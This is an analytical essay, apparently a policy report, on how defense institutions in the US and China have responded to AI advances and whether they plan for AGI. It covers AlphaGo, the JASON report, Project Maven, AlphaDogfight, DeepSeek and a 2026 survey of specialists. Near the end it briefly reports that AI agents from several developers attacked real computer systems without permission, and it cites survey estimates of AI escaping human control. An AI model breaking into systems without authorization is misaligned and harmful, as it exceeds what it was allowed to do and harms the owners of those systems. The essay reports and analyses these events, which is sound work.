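A typical turn in the board game Go offers about 250 legal moves, so a program cannot examine every sequence more than a few moves ahead. James Lighthill had warned about this explosion of possibilities in 1973. AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory Google DeepMind, learned which moves to ignore, so during a match it searched ahead only along promising lines. *AlphaGo and Beyond*, by the China analyst Kania (2017), describes the program's two kinds of neural network, one that selects moves and one that evaluates positions. They learned from the games of human experts and then from games the program played against itself.

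In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. Chinese censors had barred websites from showing the match live.

The matches showed that a machine could learn judgment that experts can't write down as rules, which had been the main obstacle for expert systems. They did not show that a machine could do this in a war. Both players in Go see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practice millions of times because a simulated game is identical to a real one. A program with superhuman play can also have serious weaknesses, which an enemy would look for. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat KataGo, a program similar to AlphaGo, in 14 games out of 15 by using a weakness that researchers had used another program to find.

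Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) paid more attention to how Go resembles war. The PLA held high-level seminars on the match with Lee, and one Chinese commentary said that "Go and warfare are quite similar," with the player as commander. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) traces how military writers used the match to argue that AI could help commanders analyze and plan. Some predicted a battlefield "singularity," a point at which combat moves too fast for people to make each decision. That would not require AGI, since machines would only have to make particular decisions faster than people.

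Kania suggests that the idea appealed to the PLA because it had no recent combat experience, relied heavily on simulation, and had senior commanders who tended to distrust their subordinates. She adds that commanders who dislike delegating to people might not want to delegate to machines. She also warns that the PLA had no formal AI strategy and that its writers disagreed. Some were perhaps irrationally enthusiastic, while others cautioned that AI was not "all powerful." In later work, she noted that Chinese military writers used "intelligentized," their main term for AI-driven warfare, somewhat inconsistently.

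In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) for the industry and listed military uses, including support for command decisions. An essay from the Hoover Institution attributes the government's strong support for AI "to some extent" to concern about Western superiority after AlphaGo.

Much of China's AI policy was already under way when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. A 2015 industrial plan covered robotics and self-driving vehicles, and the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu had been lobbying for a national "China Brain" program since that year. The government issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after the match, so officials had probably started drafting it earlier. Chinese planners were also watching the United States, where the Pentagon had made AI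 central to its Third Offset strategy, an effort to regain a military advantage over China and Russia. AlphaGo probably added urgency and drew officers' attention to AI's possible use in command decisions, but China would very likely have had a national AI policy without it.

### The JASON report

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, gave the Pentagon a much less enthusiastic interpretation of AlphaGo. The Pentagon's research office had asked the group about AGI because existing robots coped badly with open, uncertain environments. In its request, the office wrote that researchers "must develop the science base" for AGI. Pentagon officials were interested in AGI, but the outside experts advised restraint.

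JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes AGI as the attempt to build machines that can perform any task a person might do. The panel found "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI, but it called the effect of neural networks since about 2010 revolutionary and expected AI to be integral to most future defense systems.

The panel began its case against an AGI revolution with games. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue won at chess, a New York Times article predicted that a computer champion at Go would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. The program that eventually became champion combined neural networks, search and practice, but it played only that game. The panel saw that progress elsewhere in AI also came one subject at a time, and usually required a large set of examples that people had labeled.

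Neural networks were also unreliable in ways nobody could predict. The panel described one that identified a panda in a photograph with 57.7 percent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that people would see as random noise, the network labeled the panda a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON thought such mistakes might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in weapons. It also noted that none of the Pentagon's plans for the Third Offset depended on AGI. It therefore recommended only modest spending on AGI and much more on AI that helps people do their jobs.

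This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2016, and the panel had heard from researchers who worked on general intelligence. But its argument about games is more convincing as a response to one headline than as a general rule. The panel expected each new success to shift the boundary between AI and AGI. If people reclassify every success as narrow, no success can count as evidence that AGI is closer.

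The JASON panel showed a street scene with an accordion player and said that no machine could yet discuss whether a passerby would put money in the player's tip bag, though a large enough data set might make this possible. Commercial models could discuss photographs in this way by late 2023. JASON told the Pentagon to track fast-moving areas of AI, but it did not suggest reviewing its conclusion about AGI if a machine passed such a test.

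It is hard to find a budget or office that the report changed. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* that officials read and carefully consider all JASON reports, while Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists called them "purely advisory." The week the Federation publicized the report, the Pentagon was promoting a different kind of AI, a swarm of tiny drones that could fly in formation and make collective decisions.

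### Project Maven and the Joint AI Center

In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, its best-known AI project of the period, to deal with the familiar problem of having more video than analysts could watch. Maven was meant to find people, vehicles and hostile activity automatically in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. After its employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for the project.

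Maven began three months before China published its AI plan, so the plan cannot have caused it. Better image recognition, a backlog of video and the Third Offset are enough to explain it.

Rivalry with China is a more plausible reason why the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to coordinate its AI projects. By then China had its AI plan, and President Vladimir Putin of Russia had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. NDU Press (2019) attributes the surge of interest in military AI partly to the ambitions of potential adversaries and growing fear of a "Sputnik moment."

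The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) gives the JAIC's budget as $1.75 billion over six years, or about $290 million a year. The Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI grew by about 50 percent, from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $927 million in fiscal 2020, though these totals are uncertain because the Pentagon had no separate budget line for AI. The increase was substantial, but it began before the JAIC existed and still left AI with little more than one-thousandth of the defense budget.

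None of this required officials to believe in AGI. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in the same report that experts generally thought AGI was many decades away.

### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

In August 2020 DARPA invited fighter pilots to watch an AI program fly simulated dogfights. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) describes how software from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, defeated programs from seven other companies and then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign "Banger," had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. An evenly matched program would have won all five fights only about 3 percent of the time.

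The AI program had large advantages, however. Aviation Today (2020) reports that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* adds that the fights used only guns and that the program could ignore Air Force training rules, such as the one against passing within 500 feet of another plane. Banger never hit his opponent, but he survived longer in each round as he tried to learn its methods, which suggests that the rules he had learned in training accounted for part of the gap. Colonel Dan Javorsek, DARPA's program manager, admitted that simulation is "doomed to succeed," and The Next Web (2020) raises the possibility that the AI had exploited a quirk of the simulator.

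Javorsek wanted to change pilots' minds and said the event would be a success if it convinced just a couple of them. The military's work on AI pilots predated the event. DARPA had organized the trials to attract developers to its Air Combat Evolution program, which already planned to move from simulations to small drones and then to larger aircraft. Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* reports that Heron already had a minor subcontract on Skyborg, an Air Force program for autonomous drones. Javorsek estimated that even a perfect system would take about ten years to reach a combat fighter.

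DARPA then moved from simulation to real aircraft. In December 2022, AI programs began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. In September 2023, the X-62A flew close-range dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The AI had to obey flight-safety rules, which the simulation had not required. DARPA did not announce who won. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during mock combat in May 2024.

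The X-62A flights were much better evidence than the 5–0 score in AlphaDogfight because they involved real aircraft, though the other pilot was cooperating in a test and had no reason to hide. DARPA treated AlphaDogfight as the first of several tests, unlike Billy Mitchell, who had treated the sinking of an anchored battleship as proof of his whole theory. In 2023 the Air Force was planning for about 1,000 drones to fly alongside its fighters. It would probably have made these plans anyway because of the high price of crewed aircraft and the possibility of war with China, but AlphaDogfight and the X-62A may have made pilots more willing to accept the drones.

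### ChatGPT and Task Force Lima

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 final report to Congress and the president, observed that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's. The Pentagon did not create an office for language models in response.

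OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, about two and a half years after GPT-3. It used an improved version of the same kind of model, and anyone with a web browser could try it. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, created Task Force Lima to study how the Pentagon should use such models. The task force collected more than 180 possible uses, such as drafting documents and searching records.

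ChatGPT could handle a wide range of tasks, but it also invented facts, and agencies had no good way to protect secrets that employees typed into it. The Space Force temporarily banned its personnel from using such tools in September 2023. In December 2024 the Pentagon closed Task Force Lima and replaced it with an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which had $100 million for trials in areas such as planning, logistics and intelligence.

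The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, which had absorbed the JAIC in 2022, would probably have studied language models eventually, and ChatGPT very likely made it do so sooner. But Task Force Lima treated the models as software to adopt safely. Its job did not include assessing how a much more capable successor might affect the balance of power.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in its annual report. The commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. This is much stricter than the definition in the 2025 Senate bill. The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and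 data center companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely examined the report and found no evidence in it for that claim. The report did document Chinese investment in AI and the military value of AI in general. These are good reasons to compete, but they do not show that Beijing was racing toward AGI.

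Officials considering the atomic bomb had an estimate of what it would require, but nobody could give Congress a similar estimate for AGI. In 1941, before the United States committed to the Manhattan Project, British scientists estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to 1,800 tons of TNT. The estimate was imprecise, but officials learned from it what they would have to produce, and experiments could test the physics behind it.

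Congress did not create the program, but thirteen months later it passed a law establishing a committee to make policy on AGI. Like the warnings about China's 2017 plan, the recommendation named a rival, but it included no new demonstration of what that rival could do.

### DeepSeek

Two months later, on January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Anyone could download R1, and it performed about as well as o1, a model OpenAI had first shown the previous September. News reports said that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million.

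That figure came from the technical report on V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek developed R1:

| Stage of training V3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending it to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The $2 was an assumed rental price. DeepSeek stated that the total left out its earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the price of buying the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which would have cost about $60 million at around $30,000 each. DeepSeek said the later training that produced R1 cost another $294,000. The company's total covered one successful run, but many people compared it with American companies' total spending.

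Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered a fairer comparison, although he was a competitor and favored export controls on chips. He wrote that one of his company's models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train nine to twelve months earlier, and that the cost of a given level of ability fell about fourfold each year. At that rate, a $30 million run would cost about $9.5 million ten months later. DeepSeek's $5.6 million was lower than that, but by less than a factor of two.

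On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. DeepSeek had published the cost of V3 a month earlier without causing a panic. Since then it had released R1, and its app had topped Apple's American download chart. By that summer Nvidia was worth more than it had been before the fall, so the drop is weak evidence about how much computing power AI would need.

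President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Navy told its personnel not to use the app, the Pentagon began blocking it after some employees had connected to it, and members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from government devices. These were direct responses to DeepSeek, but the larger policies were already under way. The United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers, the day after R1 appeared, which was too soon to be a response. DeepSeek's success also did not prove that the export controls had failed, since Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023.

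Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said that his goal was AGI, but American officials mostly discussed where the app sent its users' data and how far ahead the United States still was. Their focus was partly reasonable, because R1 did little that o1 had not already done and so was weak evidence about how soon AGI might arrive. But R1 did provide strong evidence that a Chinese company could match a leading American model within months, which many people in Washington had doubted.

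DeepSeek's technical report on R1 contained evidence about AI progress. The company had trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. Its score on a difficult high school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent. AlphaGo had also improved through trial and error, but only at Go. JASON had written in 2017 that such methods could replace labeled data in special cases. A method that worked across much of mathematics and programming was a reason to revisit that judgment, but few officials mentioned the R1-Zero result in public.

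### Rivals, missions and general progress

OpenAI had already cut prices more sharply than DeepSeek did. In March 2023 it charged $30 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with GPT-4. By July 2024 it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model whose answers users often preferred to those of the original GPT-4. This drop of more than 99 percent was at least as good a sign of rapid progress as DeepSeek's training cost, but no official called it a wake-up call, presumably because OpenAI was American.

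Maven and AlphaDogfight attracted money and attention because analysts already had to watch video and pilots already had to win dogfights. GPT-3 was a more general advance than either, but it wasn't tied to any particular service or mission. ChatGPT is a partial exception. It came from an American company and had no particular military purpose, yet the Pentagon created a task force within nine months of its release. Officials could try it themselves, and their employees were already using it.

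A defense ministry has good reason to care most about rivals and its own missions. But an advance toward AGI might come from an American company and improve many kinds of work at once, without clearly being any one office's responsibility. Security agencies found it easier to respond to the AI break-ins of 2026 because defending computer networks was already part of their job.

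## What defense institutions have believed and done about AGI since 2025

In May 2025, Jim Mitre said in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* that many people in the national security community weren't up to speed on where AI might be going. A year later, most of the 111 national security specialists who answered a long survey expected AGI by 2032. By then the Pentagon had given more than a million of its people access to commercial AI models. But an official who thought AGI impossible could have supported nearly everything the Pentagon has publicly done about AI since 2025. Congress ordered one committee to plan for AGI, but no public record shows that the committee has met.

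### What the specialists expect

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 87 percent of respondents had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior intelligence officials. The survey defined an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, a stricter standard than the 2025 Senate bill's "most cognitive tasks."

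| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 63% said by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| When will systems far above human ability follow? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39% confident, 39% skeptical |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
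| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| What is the worst gap in defenses against AI threats? | Speed of response (59%), then laws and regulations (48%) |
| Who must make any decision to use nuclear weapons? | 96% said a human |

Only a minority of this group therefore believed that AGI is possible but far off. Respondents disagreed much more about how dangerous AGI would be and how much danger to accept. In exchange for American leadership in AI, 35 percent would accept less than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, while 12 percent would accept a 20 percent chance or higher.

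In a foreword, IST's chief executive and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, write that most respondents already put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That overstates the result, because only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers about both the risk and the level they would accept. About 25 of those 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and another nine put the two in the same range, which together is less than a third of everyone surveyed.

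The survey also asked respondents to describe the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found near-universal agreement that the community underestimates the pace of progress and adapts slowly. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others blamed a shortage of technical staff, which leaves the government unable to check what companies tell it.

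These answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the question presumed there was a gap by asking for the biggest one, and answering it was optional. Some respondents thought leaders both overestimated current models and underestimated the work needed to fit them into military equipment. A vocal minority rejected AGI as a basis for policy and argued that companies define it to attract investment. So even some people who work on AI policy still object to AGI as a planning concept, as Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2025.

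### Why 111 people can't speak for the establishment

IST used a convenience sample. It sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 to each person who finished. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this method may favor people who already think AI is an important policy issue. It very probably did, since 85 percent of the respondents work on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. More of them named technology policy as an area of expertise (55 percent) than defense, command and weapons (35 percent). Officers who manage ammunition or write the Navy's budget had little chance of being invited.

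The result might not hold even for the people IST invited, because 239 of them didn't answer. If all 111 respondents gave a date, about 70 of them expected AGI by 2032. The share of everyone invited who expected this could then be anywhere from 20 percent, if none of the other 239 agreed, to 88 percent, if all of them did. The true share is probably not at either extreme, but the survey can't narrow the range.

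The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, paid for the survey. That doesn't make the answers false, and staff of the Forecasting Research Institute helped analyze them, but it is another reason to ask a random sample of officials the same questions.

Shanahan and his co-author think the community has reached the right conclusions but failed to act on them. The survey fits another explanation at least as well. The specialists who expect AGI may not be the officials who set budgets and write war plans. In that case, the two groups disagree, and the second may be as skeptical as ever. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a survey that compared AI specialists with everyone else.

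### The January strategy and GenAI.mil

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth promised in a January 2026 AI strategy to make the military "AI-first." *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want.

Whether the claim is right depends on the job. If a staff officer uses a model to draft a memo and checks it before sending, occasional mistakes probably do less harm than going without the tool. If an AI agent can change settings across a military network, one unintended action could do far more harm than a few months' delay. The balance also shifts as systems become more capable and independent, so someone who expected AGI by 2032 would want to know when the claim stops holding. A month before Hegseth issued the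 strategy, Congress had told the Pentagon, when writing security rules for AI contractors, to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of reducing security risks.

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, gives its personnel access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using it. He also estimated, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, that about 80,000 people in the department had used AI before. In May, Stanley had estimated that there were more than 3 million potential users, so perhaps two-thirds of them now use the platform each week. However, Collins (2026) writes in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the Pentagon made its use mandatory, so the weekly figure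 partly reflects compliance with that requirement.

Some of the reported time savings are large. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that an Army corps had written a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to 12 months. The official's office wants the platform to succeed, and nobody has published a comparison of the orders' quality.

The military also used AI in combat. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the AI chief told a House subcommittee that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets since February in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He also described drone swarms, simulations and plans for data centers large enough to train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data, but did not mention AGI.

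The Pentagon has adopted AI much faster than it has tested it. Congress gave the department until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028, about two years after GenAI.mil launched, to finish assessing its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system is major under the law only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and that systems still in research are exempt. A very powerful model used by a small team could therefore go unassessed.

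### The June memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that pushed the same policy further. He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies.

A dispute with Anthropic had recently given the Pentagon a reason to want several AI suppliers. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network. Contract talks then broke down over Anthropic's limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk," and by early May it had signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and several others for classified work.

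The memorandum also required the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The existing directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A revision could matter a great deal in war, but it concerns how much freedom to give machines in general, whether or not anyone builds AGI.

### The AGI steering committee

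In December 2025, Congress assigned responsibility for AGI within the Pentagon to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the services belong to it. According to the legislative text in AGORA, the committee must forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, develop ways to defend against it, and consider how people could override such systems.

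The bill that Senator Rounds introduced in the U.S. Senate had called this body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress dropped AGI from the name but kept it in the duties, so the committee's title says less about AGI than its job does. (The opposite later happened to the Pentagon's AI office.)

The law required Hegseth to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and its members to meet at least every three months. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material by June 30 that showed whether the committee existed or had met, and none seems to have appeared since. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either fact, so the lack of public material is only weak evidence of neglect. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days.

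Better reasons to worry about the committee are that Congress gave it no staff or budget and that its members already have some of the busiest jobs in the Pentagon. They may delegate the work to subordinates who can write a report but can't settle a dispute between the Army and the Air Force. Even if the committee started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's authority expires 11 months after the due date, and it has nothing else to deliver in that time.

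### The proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed something much more demanding. His text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's AI chief. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattack, persuasion, research and self-improvement. The initiative would have to:

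- define levels of AGI that intelligence agencies could use to decide what to look for
- run war games on crises that AGI might cause, and write plans for responding to them
- study how to keep the most dangerous models from spreading, perhaps with rules like those for nuclear secrets
- assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure project.

Harrigan also wanted at least half of the technical staff to have graduate training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. The staff would spend at least 90 days at a time working in leading AI laboratories, and every general and admiral would take a course covering the likely path of AGI. These requirements would address the shortage of expertise that IST's respondents complained about. Planners could also act on them before anyone agrees on when AGI will arrive, as Mitre and Predd had urged.

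It is unclear what happened to the proposal. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities among the bill's technology provisions but doesn't list the initiative, though a short news summary could easily omit it even if the bill included it. The bill was still far from becoming law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's version with one that had passed only a Senate committee.

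Before Harrigan, Representative John Moolenaar proposed a Pentagon initiative in 2025 to study advanced AI and China's pursuit of it, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*. Some members of Congress clearly no longer treat AGI as science fiction, but filing an amendment takes almost no effort, so the proposals are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole believes.

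### What caught officials' attention in 2026

Officials took more notice of AI in 2026 mainly because it became better at breaking into computers. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. The British government tested the model's hacking ability, and the National Security Agency reportedly gained access to the model. Over the summer, AI agents from several developers attacked real systems without permission.

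Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, called Anthropic's Mythos model a "separate national security moment" in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). He meant that it was separate from the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, because the government had to secure its networks against the model's abilities whatever it thought of the company. His concern was about software flaws, and an official could share that concern without having any opinion about AGI.

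The last answers to IST's survey came in on July 15, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in on July 21, so the summer's incidents can't explain the survey's results, including some respondents' expectation of losing control of AI. The incidents might have raised their estimates since then, but nobody has surveyed them again.

### "Super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. The stated reason was that the old term no longer reflects what the technology can do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* The order doesn't require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants.

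Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, but the government's new usage covers even a program that sorts invoices. The order is therefore not evidence of whether officials expect machines to surpass people. It also makes their expectations harder to determine, because later searches of Pentagon documents for the term will return thousands of references to ordinary software. The steering committee must still report on "artificial general intelligence" because a statute uses that term.

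Five days after the order, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Michael is one of its three other leaders, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Hegseth as a member. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) connects the announcement to widespread concern about rogue AI agents.

At its first meeting the Force agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability." NDTV reports that it will also set up ways for AI laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and other failures. The Force discussed no new laws or rules, though its reported charter includes the question of whether the law should require such warnings. Scott Kupor, another of its leaders, rejected a broad slowdown in AI development but said the government would not simply wait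 for companies to vouch for themselves. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes his interest in outside audits whose results officials could check.

The Force has 120 days to report to the president. If that period began with the announcement, its report is due on February 1, 2027, one day after the steering committee's. Michael's office answers to the deputy secretary who co-chairs the committee, so the same small group of officials may be preparing both reports.

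After Trump formed the Force, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov reports that the office has a new logo, web address and social media accounts, but that its existing programs, contract competitions and partnerships continue. Stanley said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes," which Maven and GenAI.mil had already done under the old name.

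### Words, adoption and strategy

Renaming a program changes only what people call it. Adoption puts existing technology to use. A change of strategy alters plans, intelligence collection, authority or spending to prepare for systems that don't exist yet. One test for a change of strategy is whether an official who was certain that AGI would never arrive would have taken the same step.

| Measure | Kind of change | Would it make sense without AGI? |
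|---|---|---|
| "Super intelligence" order and renamed office | Word | Yes |
| GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System | Adoption | Yes |
| June memorandum | Adoption, plus new rules for autonomous weapons | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force | Possibly strategy | Mostly, because today's models can already cause the harms it is studying |
| Steering committee | Strategy, if it does its job | No |
| AGI Preparedness Initiative | Strategy, but only proposed | No |

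People who expect AGI soon would also want the military to learn to use today's models, so adopting them isn't evidence that the military doubts AGI is near. Adoption is roughly what Horowitz and Kahn recommended, and it gives an institution more people who understand the technology. But even with two million people using a chatbot to draft orders, the Joint Chiefs would still need a plan for what to do if a rival's laboratory, or an American one, announces a system that does the work of a million programmers.

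Intelligence agencies could also be tracking foreign AGI projects in secret, and war planners could have written contingency plans that haven't been published. The Soviet missile estimates show how long a lively internal argument can stay hidden. The public record shows only that when officials publicly discuss how AI will change war, they almost always talk about using it and very rarely about AGI.

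### Britain and China

Britain has assigned much of this work to civilians. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests leading models before and after release, which gives ministers some of the independent evidence that IST's respondents found lacking in Washington. Ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, and it continued to test models. The British armed forces, like the Pentagon, have concentrated on adopting AI. The government's June 2025 defense review led it to commit more than £1 billion to a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027.

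China's military beliefs are much harder to establish. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military purchasing documents that found sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. This shows that the PLA wants AI for particular missions, but a military that expected AGI within five years would buy the same tools. The civilian government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, while companies such as DeepSeek openly pursue AGI. None of this shows how Chinese commanders think AGI would affect the balance of power, a question that Congress has told the steering committee to study.

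## Why incentives to inflate threats have not produced alarm about AGI

Defense institutions usually gain money and standing from large, uncertain threats. During the missile gap, for example, the Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and stood to gain the most from them. AGI looks like an ideal threat of this kind, because its effects might be enormous and nobody can rule it out. Yet Pentagon officials rarely mention it in public. They may have examined the claims about AGI and found them weak, but other causes could explain their silence even if the claims were strong.

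### How threat inflation works

Thrall and Cramer, who edited a 2009 book on the subject, define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create more concern about a threat than disinterested analysis would justify. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four signs of it:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims about a series of questions that have little to do with one another
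- a lower standard of proof for alarming intelligence than for reassuring intelligence
- circular reasoning, such as inferring Iraq's weapons from Saddam Hussein's intentions and his intentions from the weapons.

Kaufmann studied the Bush administration's campaign for war with Iraq in 2002 and 2003. The White House controlled the intelligence and had more authority than its critics. In October 2002 it released part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents. It also changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraq to whether Iraq might attack Americans at home, which divided people who had agreed on containment. The press, outside experts and the opposition party did little to correct the exaggerations. Scholars still disagree about why the campaign worked. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor public fear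 after September 11 explains its success.

The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that such exaggeration is normal in Washington. He and Christopher Preble edited *A Dangerous World*, a Cato Institute volume whose introduction quotes Senators John McCain and Jim Inhofe saying they could not remember a more dangerous world, though both had been adults during the Cuban missile crisis.

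In a chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors a smaller American role abroad, Benjamin Friedman argues that agencies use testimony, leaks and sponsored research to promote dangers that justify their existing missions. Secrecy makes their claims hard to check, but independent intelligence agencies can correct them. So can rival services, especially when budgets are shrinking. Friedman also argues that the response to a threat depends on who would gain from acting and who would bear the burden. The table applies his four combinations of the two to AI, with examples that are not his.

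| Who gains from acting | Who pays | Predicted response | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Everyone, a little | Expensive and aggressive | Buying drones to counter China |
| Everyone, a little | A few | Weak | Limits on American AI laboratories |
| A few | A few | Controversial but more balanced | The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, which helped its rivals |
| Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Indifferent | Contingency plans for AGI |

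Older studies of bureaucracy support part of this theory. Halperin, Clapp and Kanter argue in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* that agencies have interests to preserve and promote. Halperin held that each service has an "essence," the work its dominant group considers most important, and neglects whatever lies outside it. James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* that agencies care about their autonomy as well as their budgets and often resist tasks that don't fit their culture. An agency might therefore decline to take on a threat that could bring it more money if responding would mean becoming a different kind of agency.

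### No service has a weapon to sell

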